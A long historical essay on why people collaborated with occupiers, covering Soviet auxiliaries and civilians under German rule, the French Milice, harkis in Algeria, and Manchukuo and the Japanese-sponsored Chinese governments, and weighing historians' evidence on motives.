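Hitler said in the summer of 1941 that only Germans should ever bear arms, because arming a subject people would one day backfire. His commanders in the east needed men and often ignored him. By January 1942 the army had registered 4,250 Soviet citizens in its ranks. Stahel thinks the true number was far higher, because units under-reported men they were not supposed to have. Osprey Publishing's *Hitler's Eastern Legions* dates the official acceptance of these helpers to September 1941. At first they were not supposed to be armed, in case they shot their officers.

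Watching recruits do small jobs first is a weak test of their loyalty. Suppose one recruit in ten secretly works for the resistance, and the occupier has all the recruits guard a potato store. If each job exposes half of the remaining infiltrators, two jobs reduce their share to 2.7 percent. But careful infiltrators will guard the potatoes well, because this does the resistance almost no harm, and then their share stays at one in ten. The occupier learns much more from a task that an infiltrator would hate to do.

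Killing a resister is such a task, and it also changes the recruit's interests, because the dead man's comrades will now come after him. The Guatemalan army did not arm its patrols until patrolmen had killed guerrillas and guerrillas had killed patrolmen. When some patrolmen hesitated to kill, an officer made them choose executioners by lot, then had the victim tied to a tree and ordered every man in the patrol to stab him. Some were soon volunteering. An American officer in the Philippines around 1900 noticed that Filipinos who had compromised themselves by changing sides seemed the most eager to hunt down the remaining rebels.

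Rebels can unintentionally bind auxiliaries to the occupier. The Portuguese in Mozambique armed village headmen because the rebels had already murdered many of them and the rest expected to be next. Even men whom an army has forced into a militia may come to hate the rebels who attack it.

The French Milice followed a similar course, though it is not clear that the Germans planned it. Vichy founded the Milice in January 1943, and resisters began killing its members that spring. Its leader, Joseph Darnand, took a commission in the SS in August, but the Germans began to supply weapons only in November. They had reason to be careful, because according to Far Outliers, Darnand had talked about going over to the Free French shortly before he joined the SS.

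Occupiers' caution about arming locals is sometimes justified. The French army armed a Berber village in Algeria, and the village joined the independence movement, the FLN. Kalyvas was surprised to find few such cases. They may be less rare than they appear, because reports seldom mention militiamen who quietly let rebels pass at night.

### Prisoners of war

The German army captured about 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in 1941. Some 2 million of them, roughly 60 percent, were dead by February 1942, most from hunger, cold and disease in camps where the Germans gave them little food and often no shelter. When a recruiter offered bread and a coat, a prisoner might accept just to survive, whatever he thought of Stalin. According to WW2 Today, many of the Hiwis were prisoners who otherwise faced death.

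Soviet prisoners of war who expected punishment at home also had less to lose by joining German forces. Stalin's Order No. 270 of August 1941 treated officers who surrendered as deserters and made their families liable to arrest. Families of ordinary soldiers who gave themselves up could lose state support.

In *Stalin's Defectors*, Edele (2017) found that soldiers deliberately crossed the lines much more often in the Red Army than in any other Allied army, although the great majority of Soviet prisoners had not surrendered voluntarily. Most defectors wanted above all to survive the war. Many also disliked Stalin's socialism, but few wanted to fight for Germany. The number of Soviet citizens in German service is therefore a poor measure of how many supported Hitler, or even of how many would have fought Stalin given a free choice.

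The best evidence that some volunteers acted from conviction comes from the first weeks of the invasion. Stahel writes that Soviet soldiers who surrendered during those weeks often asked for weapons so that they could fight against Stalin, Communism or "the Jews". Few of them can have known yet what the camps would be like. But having just surrendered, they also had strong reason to say what their captors wanted to hear.

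### Who joined the Milice in Marseille

The French did not join the Milice out of such hunger, and its recruits are better documented. Paul Jankowski studied those in Marseille, mainly using the files of the courts that tried collaborators after the liberation. Kalyvas reports Jankowski's estimates of why they joined.

| Reason for joining | Share of recruits |
|---|---|
| To escape labour service in Germany | 25–33% |
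| Jobs and privileges | about 10% |
| Conviction | about 5% |
| Pressure from family or friends | about 5% |
| Several reasons together | the rest, about half |

Jankowski's estimate that up to 80 percent of recruits had mixed motives fits this table if the men escaping labour service count as mixed.

Jankowski's *In Defense of Fiction* (1991) describes men who joined collaborationist parties, whose members were normally exempt from the labour draft. One joined so that he could stay and feed his widowed mother, his wife, a baby, a sister whose husband was a prisoner of war, and another young relative. A policeman joined promptly after hearing on the BBC that the Germans were going to deport a third of his colleagues. The broadcasters had hoped that such news would send men to the Resistance. Party recruiters listened in cafés for complaints about the draft, and sometimes pulled men away from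 the labour inspectors just before their train left.

The defendants had a reason to tell such stories. A man who told a French court in 1945 that he had believed in Hitler's Europe could expect a heavier sentence, while one who said he had joined to escape the draft might find sympathy, because many people in the courtroom would have had a son or brother who had dodged it too. Jankowski says that pretrial statements need caution, but that they were often plausible and that witnesses often supported them. Dates also support some of the accounts, since several men joined on the very day their summons arrived. Others admitted to unflattering motives, such as a peasant from the Hérault who said he had wanted to earn some money without working very much.

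Jankowski's estimate that 5 percent of recruits joined out of conviction is probably too low, because greed and fear were safer to confess than belief. The courts also heard least from the people most committed to Germany, since several thousand miliciens withdrew there in the summer of 1944. Simon Sabiani, the boss of the main collaborationist party in Marseille, escaped as well and died in Barcelona in 1956. But even if conviction was several times as common as Jankowski thought, it would still account for only a minority of recruits.

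Some of the men who went to the Russian front had similar motives. Jankowski's evidence suggests that a quarter of the Marseille volunteers for the French anti-Bolshevik legion, and a fifth of those for the Waffen-SS, simply wanted to get away from a family quarrel, a prosecution or a miserable life. A nineteen-year-old in Grenoble joined the Waffen-SS after an argument with his father. Before that he had tried to reach the Free French in Algeria, and the police had arrested him for breaking a suspected collaborator's window.

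Jankowski thinks chance could bring a frightened young man into contact with either side, but that it didn't decide everything. In his view, resisters had some sense of a common cause, while most collaborators thought only of themselves. He points out that of 298 people arrested in Marseille for opposing Vichy or the Germans between July 1940 and December 1941, only 16 were unemployed, whereas drifters and criminals were common in the collaborationist groups.

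This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the 298 had taken risks when almost nobody else did, while the miliciens joined in 1943 and 1944, when the draft was pushing all sorts of people to choose a side. The men who fled to the woods in 1943 would make a better comparison. According to The New York Review of Books, seven of the seventeen Sabiani followers tried for working with the German police had also been in the Resistance at some point. Some, but not all, had changed sides to save their lives.

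### The auxiliaries' part in mass murder

Men who joined for food or to avoid being sent to Germany might soon be helping to kill people. In *Stalin's Defectors*, a review of Edele's book, Mirsky notes that the Germans distrusted the defectors who wore German uniform and used them more to fight partisans and kill Jews than to fight the Red Army.

In Lithuania in 1941, the SS lieutenant Joachim Hamann travelled from town to town with eight or ten Germans and a larger group of Lithuanians, shooting the Jews whom local officials and policemen had assembled. His superior, Karl Jäger, reported on 1 December that his unit and its Lithuanian helpers had killed 137,346 people, nearly all of them Jews. Jäger had little more than a hundred men of his own. In 1942 local policemen in Belarus and Ukraine surrounded the ghettos, searched for hiding places and did some of the shooting. These policemen had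 gone to school with some of the victims, so Jews with false papers could not easily deceive them.

At Treblinka, where the Germans murdered about 900,000 people, the staff consisted of some 30 Germans and Austrians and about a hundred guards. Most of the guards had been Soviet prisoners of war before the SS trained them at a camp called Trawniki. Starvation largely explains why prisoners went to Trawniki, but it explains much less about how they behaved once they had enough to eat. Some guards were far crueller than their orders required. Others ran away, at the risk of being shot if caught.

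Kalyvas, following the military historian John Lynn, distinguishes between men's reasons for joining an army, staying in it and fighting. Comrades, loot and fear of revenge can keep a man in a unit long after his original reason for joining has gone. In Marseille, the men who hunted Jews and draft evaders for German rewards also routinely robbed and blackmailed them. Antisemitism was also a motive, particularly in Lithuania and western Ukraine, where some local men attacked Jews in the first days of the invasion without being recruited.

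### Desertion as Germany lost

After Germany's defeat at Stalingrad, serving the Germans became a liability. In the spring of 1943, about 5,000 Ukrainian policemen in Volhynia deserted with their weapons, and many joined the nationalist insurgent army, which was then killing the region's Poles. Many of these men had helped kill the region's Jews the year before.

In August 1943, Vladimir Gil, a captured Soviet officer who commanded a brigade for the SS in Belarus, took most of his men over to the partisans. The brigade had burned villages and killed civilians. Such crimes bind recruits to the occupier only while the other side refuses to pardon them, and the Soviet side had promised to forgive Gil's men. Moscow even gave Gil a medal.

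In the autumn of 1943 Hitler ordered many of the eastern battalions to the west, where they could not easily desert to the Red Army. Some were defending Normandy when the Allies landed. Mutinies among the Soviet helpers were nevertheless rarer than one might have expected, according to Osprey Publishing. Most of the men had little chance of a pardon like Gil's and nowhere else to go, so they retreated with the Germans.

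The Germans captured Andrei Vlasov, a Soviet general, in 1942. They used his name in leaflets for two years but did not let him form his first divisions until the winter of 1944–45. In May 1945 one of these divisions turned on the SS in Prague to help the Czech uprising, then marched west to surrender to the Americans, but most of its men ended up in Soviet custody. A Soviet court sentenced Vlasov to death, and he was hanged in August 1946. Many of his soldiers spent years in camps or exile.

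The Greek Security Battalions fared much better, although they had served the Germans until the last weeks of the occupation. In December 1944 fighting broke out in Athens between the Communist-led resistance and the British-backed Greek government. The government needed experienced anti-Communists, so it took many of the battalions' men into its own forces.

### Algeria and Angola

Colonial powers also found many local recruits. Kalyvas quotes the historian Alistair Horne as saying that more Algerians fought on the French side than for independence at every point between 1954 and 1962. In Angola, Portugal had 61,816 locally recruited troops by 1974, while the rebels had never had more than 22,000 men. Half of Portugal's soldiers in Guinea and two-thirds of those in Mozambique were also local.

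These figures are not a reliable measure of support for colonial rule, because a government can pay, feed and conscript tens of thousands of men, while guerrillas can keep only as many as they can arm and hide. The Angolan total probably includes white settlers as well. Still, many recruits had their own reasons for joining. Algerians who joined the French army in 1959 complained of the FLN's taxes, fines and control over their daily lives.

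France called many of its Algerian auxiliaries *harkis*. The March 1962 agreement that ended the war promised that nobody would suffer for acts committed before the ceasefire. The French army disarmed most of the harkis and sent them home. In May the minister for Algerian affairs, Louis Joxe, ordered officers to stop bringing their men to France on their own initiative, but some did so anyway.

Over the following months, FLN fighters and crowds killed large numbers of harkis, often after torture and sometimes together with their families. Many of the killers had joined the FLN only around the ceasefire and needed to prove their own loyalty. Estimates of the dead run from about 10,000 to 150,000. The highest is based on an official's estimate for one district, Akbou, which others extrapolated to the whole country, though Akbou may have been unusually violent. Perhaps 80,000 to 90,000 people,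 including wives and children, reached France, where the authorities put many of them in camps behind barbed wire, some for years. In 2022 France passed a law acknowledging its responsibility for these conditions and offering compensation.

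## Soviet populations under German rule, 1941–1944

Hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens served the Germans in uniform, although Germany treated the Soviet population far worse than it treated the French or the Danes. Some villagers greeted the invaders with flowers in the summer of 1941, but by 1943 partisans controlled large areas behind the German front. The case is useful for studying how much an occupier's conduct affects the help it receives.

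The best-known view is that the Germans squandered the support of a willing population. *Reactions to the German Occupation of Soviet Russia* (Dallin, 1952) gave an early version. Dallin drew on interviews with 74 Soviet refugees and 24 former German officials, a questionnaire sent to nearly 1,000 refugees, and captured German documents. Most of the refugee material came from a Harvard project on Soviet society. The US Air Force sponsored the work, and Dallin ended with advice on what might turn the Soviet population against an invader in a future war. The refugees had chosen not to go home, so they probably disliked Soviet rule more than those who chose to return.

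### The welcome of 1941

Dallin found genuine enthusiasm for the Germans only in the territories the Soviet Union had annexed in 1939–40: the Baltic states, Bessarabia and eastern Poland, which included western Ukraine. People there had lived under Soviet rule for less than two years. On 14 June 1941, eight days before the invasion, the Soviet police began deporting about 40,000 people from the Baltic states. As the Red Army retreated, the police also shot thousands of prisoners in western Ukrainian jails.

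Dallin describes people's mood inside the old Soviet border as relief, although popular accounts often extend the enthusiasm found elsewhere to the whole country. *A Warm Welcome Turns Cold in Nazi-Occupied Ukraine* (Rees 2012), for example, describes an initial euphoria among Ukrainians in general. Grievances inside the old border were older and at least as serious. The state had taken the peasants' land and animals from 1929, and the famine of 1932–33 had killed at least 3.5 million people in Ukraine alone. Much of what people did first was practical. Peasants took horses, carts and tools from the collective farms, and townspeople carried off flour, vodka and the carpets from the offices of the secret police. These seizures reflected their view of Soviet property and are not evidence of how they viewed the Germans.

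Some Russian peasants welcomed the Germans. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, Soviet partisans reported that villagers had offered German soldiers the traditional bread and salt. The partisans had no reason to invent this. In one district peasants also collected thousands of pairs of socks, gloves and felt boots as Christmas presents for the soldiers. These gifts are harder to interpret. German soldiers were freezing that winter and often took warm clothing by force, so villagers may well have preferred to give it before it was taken.

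Photographs of civilians welcoming German troops make the welcome look more widespread than it was. The German army's propaganda companies took many of them, and a picture of a cheering crowd doesn't show the people who stayed indoors. Surviving pictures show a celebration in Rivne and people throwing stones at a statue of Lenin in Białystok, but both towns had belonged to Poland until 1939.

German reports have a similar problem. One official wrote in December 1941 that the peasants and most townspeople had "generally welcomed the downfall of Bolshevism or at least passively observed the events", a description that fits almost anyone who had not taken up arms against the Germans.

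Many of the people with the most reason to defend the Soviet system had left before the Germans arrived. By the end of 1941, the Soviet authorities had moved perhaps 4 million people out of Ukraine, about a tenth of its population, according to Edele's *Why did Ukrainian Red Army Men go over to the Germans?* (2019). The evacuees included many officials and skilled workers, and millions of young men were away in the army. Those who remained when the Germans arrived were therefore not a representative sample of Soviet opinion.

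### What turned people against the Germans

In Dallin's account, the treatment of prisoners of war was the first thing to change people's minds. Most of those captured in 1941 died within months, and the Germans openly marched columns of starving men through villages where many families had a son in the Red Army. Some peasants took in prisoners who had escaped.

Dallin found contradictory evidence of how people reacted to the murder of the Jews. Some helped the killers or approved, especially in parts of Ukraine, but others saw the murders as a warning of what the Germans might do to everyone else.

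Before the invasion, German planners had decided to feed the army from Soviet farmland and had accepted that many millions of people would starve as a result. By the winter of 1941–42, people in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Smolensk were starving. Peasants no longer trusted paper money and stopped selling grain for it, so long lines of townspeople walked to the villages, avoiding German roadblocks, to trade their belongings for potatoes.

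Edele reports that in 1944 Kyiv had 36 percent of its pre-war population and Zaporizhzhia 23 percent. Kharkiv had lost nearly half a million people, although the Soviet authorities had evacuated only about 65,000 in the autumn of 1941. Starvation explains only part of these losses. The Germans had also murdered the cities' Jews and sent workers to Germany, the Red Army had drafted many men, and other residents had moved to the countryside to find food.

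Peasants ate better, but they had hoped above all for the end of the collective farms. The Germans promised this in leaflets but mostly kept the farms, because it was easier to requisition grain from one communal store than from a hundred households. Dallin calls their land reform little more than nominal. The Germans also brought back some landowners who had lost their estates in the revolution, and in several places villagers murdered them.

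The Germans began taking large numbers of workers early in 1942. By the usual estimates, they sent about 2.8 million Soviet civilians to Germany during the war, most of them from Ukraine. Some of the first went willingly. When volunteers ran out, the Germans and their local police surrounded markets and churches and seized whoever was there. Dallin thought the labor deportations did far more than the murder of the Jews to make people choose a side, because young people often fled into the woods to avoid being taken.

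Reprisals against villages began in 1941. That September, the German high command ordered the execution of 50 to 100 Communists for each German soldier whom partisans killed. Kosyk's *The Third Reich and Ukraine* reproduces a German notice announcing that troops had burned the villages of Baranivka and Obukhivka and shot Obukhivka's population. In it, the Germans asked readers whether they wanted the same fate. Soviet guerrillas, who had at least passive support from people in the area, had provoked these reprisals. The killing was on a much larger scale in Belarus, where the historian Christian Gerlach estimates that German operations against partisans killed about 345,000 people, most of them unarmed villagers.

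German units behaved differently from one another. Anderson (1995), who studied reprisals behind the southern front, found that they depended on the commander's personality and the local military situation as well as on ideology. Dallin thought that the local commandant or farm supervisor influenced public opinion more than the planners in Berlin did. The refugees in his study particularly resented humiliation, such as latrines marked "Only for Germans". He had the impression that the average person minded a quiet arrest by the Soviet secret police less than a public whipping.

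The Germans let many churches reopen, and this was the only change that people clearly still regarded as an improvement after they had lost hope in the rest of German rule.

### When the mood changed

Dallin dates the general change to around the late winter of 1941–42, after which hostility kept growing until the Germans left. The table combines his account with dates from general histories. All the dates are approximate because nobody could carry out an honest opinion poll.

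| Area | Main German authority | First reaction | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic states | Civilian | Enthusiasm | Disappointment from late 1941, but many people still feared the Soviets more |
| Western Ukraine | Civilian | Enthusiasm | From September 1941 among nationalists, when the Germans arrested their leaders |
| Central and eastern Ukraine | Civilian, with the army near the front | Relief | Winter of 1941–42 |
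| Belarus | Civilian in the west, army in the east | Relief | Spring and summer of 1942 |
| North-western Russia | Army | Hope | Later for some people than for others |
| North Caucasus | Army | Often friendly | No general change before the Germans retreated in early 1943 |

In north-western Russia, German land and church policies kept some people's hopes of a better life alive, according to *Soviet Russians under Nazi Occupation*, a University of Oslo notice of a book by the historian Johannes Due Enstad.

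Some German officials recognised the change and explained it much as Dallin later did. In a secret memorandum of October 1942, Otto Bräutigam, a senior official in the ministry for the occupied east, complained that Germany now had to find millions of workers in the east after letting its prisoners starve, and that people had realised their "liberation" was a pretext for enslaving them. He wanted a different policy, so he had a reason to blame the existing one.

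The Harvard interviews took place about eight years after the events. By 1950 few people would have wanted to admit that they had liked the Germans, so some may have remembered becoming disillusioned earlier than they had.

### German brutality or the balance of force

The timing fits Dallin's explanation, but it fits another equally well. The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, just before the mood changed. Until then, villagers could reasonably think the Germans would stay for good. If people mainly follow whoever seems likely to hold their village, as Kalyvas argues and as Anderson found in one part of Ukraine, they would have become less cooperative that winter however the Germans had behaved.

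Much of what Dallin's refugees described supports this view. Partisans would visit a village at night and punish people for cooperating with the Germans, who returned by day and shot people for helping the partisans. Some villages appointed two elders, one to deal with each side. Elsewhere the men took turns at the job because it was so dangerous. Brothers sometimes served on opposite sides, often by accident, and Dallin knew of people who had changed sides four or five times. Brakel (2004), in a review of *Harvest of Despair*, points out that a villager in western Ukraine might have to deal with even more armed groups, since Ukrainian nationalists, Soviet partisans and the Polish Home Army all fought there.

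A comparison of Ukraine and Belarus also suggests that force influenced people's behavior more than brutality did. Dallin thought German rule was slightly milder in Belarus than in Ukraine, yet Belarus had the stronger partisan movement. This was probably because partisans could hide in its forests and marshes, whereas much of Ukraine is open steppe.

But brutality could also change how people responded to force. Suppose a young man thinks he has a 10 percent chance of dying if he joins the partisans and a 2 percent chance if he stays at home. He will probably stay. Once the Germans start burning villages and deporting people his age, the risk of staying may rise to 15 percent, which gives him a good reason to leave. The garrison is as strong as before, and he may think no better of Stalin, but obeying the Germans no longer protects him. Dallin and Kalyvas can therefore both be right about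 him, because German conduct determined how much safety he could get by cooperating.

### How loyal people were to the Soviet state

A third explanation is that the Germans never had much support to lose. Leningrad and Moscow held out in 1941, and Dallin knew of no successful political uprising behind the Soviet lines even when the Red Army was close to collapse. When the army returned, people in many places greeted it with joy. In March 1944 villagers and refugees in Chervonyi Stav, near Kherson, came out of hiding in tears to meet it.

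These facts are as hard to interpret as the flowers of 1941. The Soviet police were still working behind the lines in 1941, so the lack of an uprising may show only that the police were effective. The people of Chervonyi Stav were also greeting armed soldiers who had just arrived. Their joy was probably sincere, since they had already risked hiding from a forced German evacuation, but they may have been glad that German rule had ended rather than that Stalin's had returned.

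Karel Berkhoff's study of German-ruled Ukraine gives some support to the idea of a common Soviet identity. As Edele summarises it, most ordinary Ukrainians counted Russians among "our people" and blamed the famine on the Bolsheviks, not on Russia. This would have limited the appeal of Ukrainian nationalism in the east, where Dallin found open hostility to nationalists from Galicia. But feeling close to Russians did not imply loyalty to Stalin. Berkhoff also argues in *Harvest of despair* that the Soviet mentality worked against solidarity, which helps explain why most people did not resist the Germans. In his account, the Soviet past made people more passive, not more determined to defend the Soviet state.

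Red Army soldiers who crossed to the German side provide better evidence of motives, because German officers questioned them soon afterwards. At least 117,000 men crossed between 1942 and 1945. Edele analysed the records of 334 who came over to one German division between April 1942 and December 1943. The table lists their reasons; a man could give more than one.

| Reason for crossing | All 334 defectors | The 46 Ukrainians |
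|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the Soviet political system | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Belief that the war was lost | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| German leaflets | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| Living conditions in the Red Army | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Wish to return to family | 12.3% | 30.4% |
| Wish simply to survive | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Memories of fair treatment in the First World War | 3.0% | 0% |
| Wish to fight Stalin on the German side | 1.2% | 0% |

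More than a third of these men objected to Stalin's system, and they crossed to the German side even though the Germans had already starved most of their earlier prisoners. This is hard to reconcile with strong Soviet loyalty. But only four of the men (1.2 percent) wanted to fight for Germany, which weakens the claim that hatred of Stalin could easily have been turned into an army against him.

The defectors' answers are reasonably trustworthy. The Germans wanted to know what would persuade more soldiers to desert, so their officers had a reason to record the truth. If the men had only been trying to please the Germans, Edele would have expected many more to say they hated Jews. But the sample comes from one division and leaves out 1941, when defections were probably most common and German victory looked most likely.

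Ukrainians were slightly over-represented among Soviet defectors, but they made up only about 16 percent of the Soviet citizens fighting for Germany, compared with more than 21 percent of the Soviet population. The Germans had also occupied all of Ukraine, which should have made recruiting there easier. If suffering under Stalin had been enough to make people fight for Hitler, one would expect a higher Ukrainian share.

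Edele concludes, in line with other recent research, that most people thought their interests conflicted with those of both regimes. Dallin had reached a similar view in 1952. He believed that most people wanted what he called a "third solution", which neither army was offering, with free schools and medical care but without terror or collective farms.

### Whether milder rule would have won people over

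In his 1957 book on German rule in Russia, Dallin argued that gentler treatment had won real support wherever the Germans tried it. Lee wrote in a later review, *German Rule in Russia, 1941-1945 by Alexander Dallin*, that the book reads at times like a series of "what-ifs".

The North Caucasus was friendlier to the Germans than Ukraine was, but it is hard to say how much of the difference came from German policy. The army ran the region without civilian administrators, and some of its commanders were relatively humane, partly because Germany wanted to impress neighbouring Turkey. Peasants also had a chance to take the collective farms' sheep. But the Germans held most of the region for only about five months, so they had little time to start mass deportations of workers, and its Muslim peoples had strong grievances against Soviet rule.

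Romania ran the area around Odessa and interfered far less in economic life than the Germans did, and private trade and culture revived there. This shows that people could live better under a laxer occupier, but not that they would have fought for it. The rule was also mild only for some. Romanian forces and their helpers murdered well over 100,000 Jews in the area, and the Germans murdered the Jews they caught in the North Caucasus.

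The argument also had political uses after the war. Former officials who had recommended a softer policy could claim that Hitler should have listened to them. Dallin interviewed 24 former officials for his book, but he also used other sources. The Spectator's review of the book, *Some Uses of Some History* (1957), warned that history in Germany was traditionally an instrument of politics and raised questions about the Nazi-era pasts of researchers at West Germany's new institutes for eastern Europe.

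Hitler invaded the Soviet Union to take its grain for Germany and its land for German settlers, not to free its people. Wróbel (2005), in another review of *Harvest of Despair*, summarises Berkhoff's view that the Nazi leaders meant to eliminate the native peoples of Ukraine to make room for colonists. The deaths of prisoners, the famine in the cities and the terror in the villages were therefore the result of a deliberate policy that killed at least a million people, not an unavoidable result of the war.

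Some of the cruelty served no purpose that the Germans themselves would have recognised a year later. Public whippings did not bring in more grain, and the prisoners of war who starved in 1941 could have worked in German factories in 1942. Had the Germans treated prisoners decently and given peasants their own plots, they would probably have faced fewer partisans, at least until they needed the land for settlers. They might even have gained more recruits by promising independence and later breaking the promise, as Japan did in Burma. But they could not have left enough food in Kyiv and Kharkiv without sending less to the army or to Germany, and they had invaded partly to get that food.

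## Manchukuo and the collaboration governments in China

Japan, like Germany in the Soviet Union, conquered towns whose officials had mostly fled. In November 1937 its army broke through the Chinese lines at Shanghai and crossed the Yangzi delta, killing and looting as it went. On 13 December it took Nanjing, the capital, where it massacred prisoners and civilians. The Nationalist government under Chiang Kai-shek moved inland to Chongqing and never signed an armistice, so Japan had no equivalent of the Vichy government to bargain with and had to create Chinese governments of its own. Brook (2008), in *Collaboration in the History of Wartime East Asia*, points out that collaboration in the delta began in the county towns, where local men made agreements with the Japanese before any collaborating government existed above them.

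### From a committee to a county government

Once the fighting troops had moved on from a town, the Japanese army sent in a pacification team. The agents were Japanese civilians, many of them on loan from the South Manchurian Railway Company. They needed somebody local to deal with, but the magistrate had usually gone, and so had most families who could afford to live in Shanghai's foreign concessions or in the far west. The agents asked whoever was left, such as shopkeepers, minor landowners and managers of charities, to form a "peace maintenance committee". Its first jobs were to bury the dead, find rice and shelter for refugees, and supply the army with porters. If the committee lasted, the agents turned it into a "self-government committee" and later into a county government with a magistrate, policemen and taxes.

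A committee took office in Nanjing on 1 January 1938 under Tao Xisan, who led the local branch of the Red Swastika Society. Workers from this religious charity buried tens of thousands of bodies. Another committee member, an auctioneer named Wang Chengdian, found food for refugees and also helped the Japanese army recruit women for its brothels. A new city government replaced the committee that spring.

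Brook thinks timing mattered more than personal ties to Japan, which Chinese historians have often used to explain why such men collaborated. Tao had a Japanese law degree, but Nanjing's pre-war mayor had also studied in Japan and still left with the Nationalists. Most of the county elites who worked with the Japanese had never been to Japan. In the first weeks nobody knew whether the Japanese would stay, and only a few people took the risk of working with them. By the spring of 1938 their hold on the delta looked firm, and more people joined them, as Kalyvas's theory of control would predict.

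Flattery of the Japanese is poor evidence of what people thought. In January 1939 a residents' association in Shanghai wrote to the city's collaborationist government about a local administrative matter, and in the letter praised Japan's advanced culture and the deep love that "committed and benevolent Japanese" felt for China. Brook thinks people had to use such language to get something done. The same year Kato Kozan, a pacification agent in Zhenjiang, was pleased to hear everyone talking about "working together" with Japan. Brook suggests that when Kato couldn't hear them, people used the word *hanjian*, meaning a traitor to the Han Chinese.

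The committees often barely functioned. Their members came and went quickly, because most found the work harder than expected. The army that had wrecked the town was also their only protection, and guerrillas could reach them whenever it left. Guerrilla attacks also put a committee's neighbours in danger. Brook describes how the army killed well over a hundred villagers after a land mine blew up a truck carrying two dozen Japanese soldiers. Some officials served both sides. Walter Judd, an American missionary doctor, told Congress in April 1939 that he knew a magistrate in an occupied city who passed 30 percent of his taxes to the guerrillas. Judd was campaigning for China and had reason to pick such a case, but the magistrate could hardly have done this if the Japanese had been able to check his books.

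One reviewer criticised Brook's book for not discussing the problem of generalising from one city to another. A writer on the East Asian history blog Frog in a Well called this criticism unfair. The delta was rich, and the Japanese army held its towns and railways firmly compared with elsewhere in China. If committees struggled there, they probably did no better in poorer counties farther from the railway.

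### Manchukuo

Japan had already built a much stronger client state in Manchuria. Officers of the Kwantung Army, the force that guarded Japan's railway there, seized the region in September 1931. Its Chinese ruler, Zhang Xueliang, was away, and most of his troops withdrew without fighting. The officers then approached provincial officials and landowners, many of whom resented the taxes that Zhang and his father had raised for wars farther south. Several declared their provinces independent of China, and the state of Manchukuo was founded in March 1932. Its head was Puyi, who had lost the Chinese throne in 1912, when he was six.

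General Ma Zhanshan became a national hero by fighting the Japanese in the far north in November 1931. In early 1932 he joined Manchukuo and became its minister of war, but that April he fled with money and supplies and returned to armed resistance. Mitter's *The Manchurian Myth* examines how a story of Chinese resistance grew out of such events and became a lasting part of Chinese politics. According to Atwood's *Review of Rana Mitter, The Manchurian Myth* (2002), civilian organisations in Beijing publicised a small number of fighters until they seemed to represent the whole nation. Atwood considers the book's conclusions reliable but its evidence too thin to explain in depth why particular people collaborated. The book covers only 1931 to 1933, so it cannot show how people behaved once Manchukuo looked permanent.

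Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, but in Manchuria it claimed to have founded a sovereign country. Duara (2006) explains this choice in *The New Imperialism and the Post-Colonial Developmental State*. After the First World War, Japanese officers expected the next war to be long and wanted an industrial base that could supply it. They needed Chinese labour and the cooperation of Chinese elites, and by 1931 open annexation would have provoked too much opposition from Chinese nationalists and from abroad. Even so, the League of Nations refused to recognise the new state in 1933, and Japan left the League.

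Chinese officials held posts at every level of Manchukuo's government. Japanese officials supervised them and answered ultimately to the Kwantung Army. A Chinese minister typically signed what his Japanese deputy had drafted. Japan at first officially described Manchukuo as a friendly, independent ally, but by the 1940s Manchukuo's ambassador in Tokyo was calling it the "eldest son" of Japan's empire in Asia. In 1940 Puyi went through a ritual rebirth as the younger half-brother of the Japanese emperor.

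Japan invested almost 6 billion yen in Manchukuo between 1932 and 1941, and industrial output tripled between 1933 and 1942. The police provided clean water and vaccinated people, sometimes at gunpoint. The Japanese also took land from Chinese farmers, massacred resisters and tested biological weapons on prisoners. The authorities moved millions of villagers into guarded hamlets to cut guerrillas off from food and recruits. The hamlets gave Japan far more control of the countryside than it ever had in the rest of China.

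Over 90 percent of Manchukuo's people were Han Chinese, so the regime could not claim to represent a separate nation. Instead, it claimed to stand for Asian tradition and harmony among the region's peoples. These claims attracted Confucian monarchists, old warlords and, in the largest numbers, members of religious movements that earlier Chinese governments had persecuted. One of these movements, the Morality Society, claimed 8 million members in a population of 40 million.

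The regime's own mass organisation, the Concordia Association, had some 4 million members by 1943, about 10 percent of the population. Its size is almost no evidence of support, because it enrolled all officials and teachers and, from 1937, everyone aged 16 to 19. The Morality Society's figure may also be inflated, but its members had their own reasons for joining and their own aims. Duara reports that propagandists failed to get the religious societies to do war work.

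### Rival governments in Beijing and Nanjing

In January 1938 the Japanese prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, announced that Japan would no longer deal with Chiang's government. Japan had no single government ready to replace it, because each Japanese army in China sponsored its own. The table lists the main ones. The troop figures are rough, and several are foreign intelligence estimates.

| Government | Seat and dates | Chinese head | Armed forces |
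|---|---|---|---|
| Manchukuo | Changchun, 1932–45 | Puyi | about 200,000 late in the war |
| Provisional Government | Beijing, 1937–40 | Wang Kemin | 13,200 planned |
| Reformed Government | Nanjing, 1938–40 | Liang Hongzhi | 30,000 in November 1939 |
| Wang Jingwei's government | Nanjing, 1940–45 | Wang Jingwei, then Chen Gongbo | 300,000 to 683,000, with north China |

Wang Kemin and Liang Hongzhi were elderly politicians with little following, but Wang Jingwei was far better known. He had been close to Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Nationalist Party, and became head of the party and its government in 1925, shortly after Sun's death. Chiang, who commanded the army, pushed him aside the next year. Wang later returned to high office under Chiang, but he never controlled an army. Xia (2010), in *Traitors to the Chinese Race (Hanjian)*, cites the historian John Hunter Boyle's view that the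 defeat of 1926 was a major cause of Wang's decision to work with Japan in 1938.

### Wang Jingwei's case for peace

Wang's argument had some basis in 1938. China had lost its capital and main ports, and no foreign power had joined the war on its side. In June, Chiang's army broke the Yellow River dykes to stop the Japanese, and the resulting flood and famine killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese. Wang thought further fighting would destroy the country and benefit only the Communists.

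In November 1938 Wang Jingwei's representatives reached a secret understanding with Japanese officers, who agreed that Japan would withdraw its troops within two years of peace. Wang left Chongqing in December. A few days later Prime Minister Konoe publicly stated Japan's terms but left out the withdrawal. Wang called for peace anyway, but hardly any generals followed him. In March 1939 Chiang Kai-shek's agents tried to kill him in Hanoi and shot his secretary by mistake. Two of his negotiators fled in January 1940 and published Japan's draft terms, which were much harsher than what the officers had promised.

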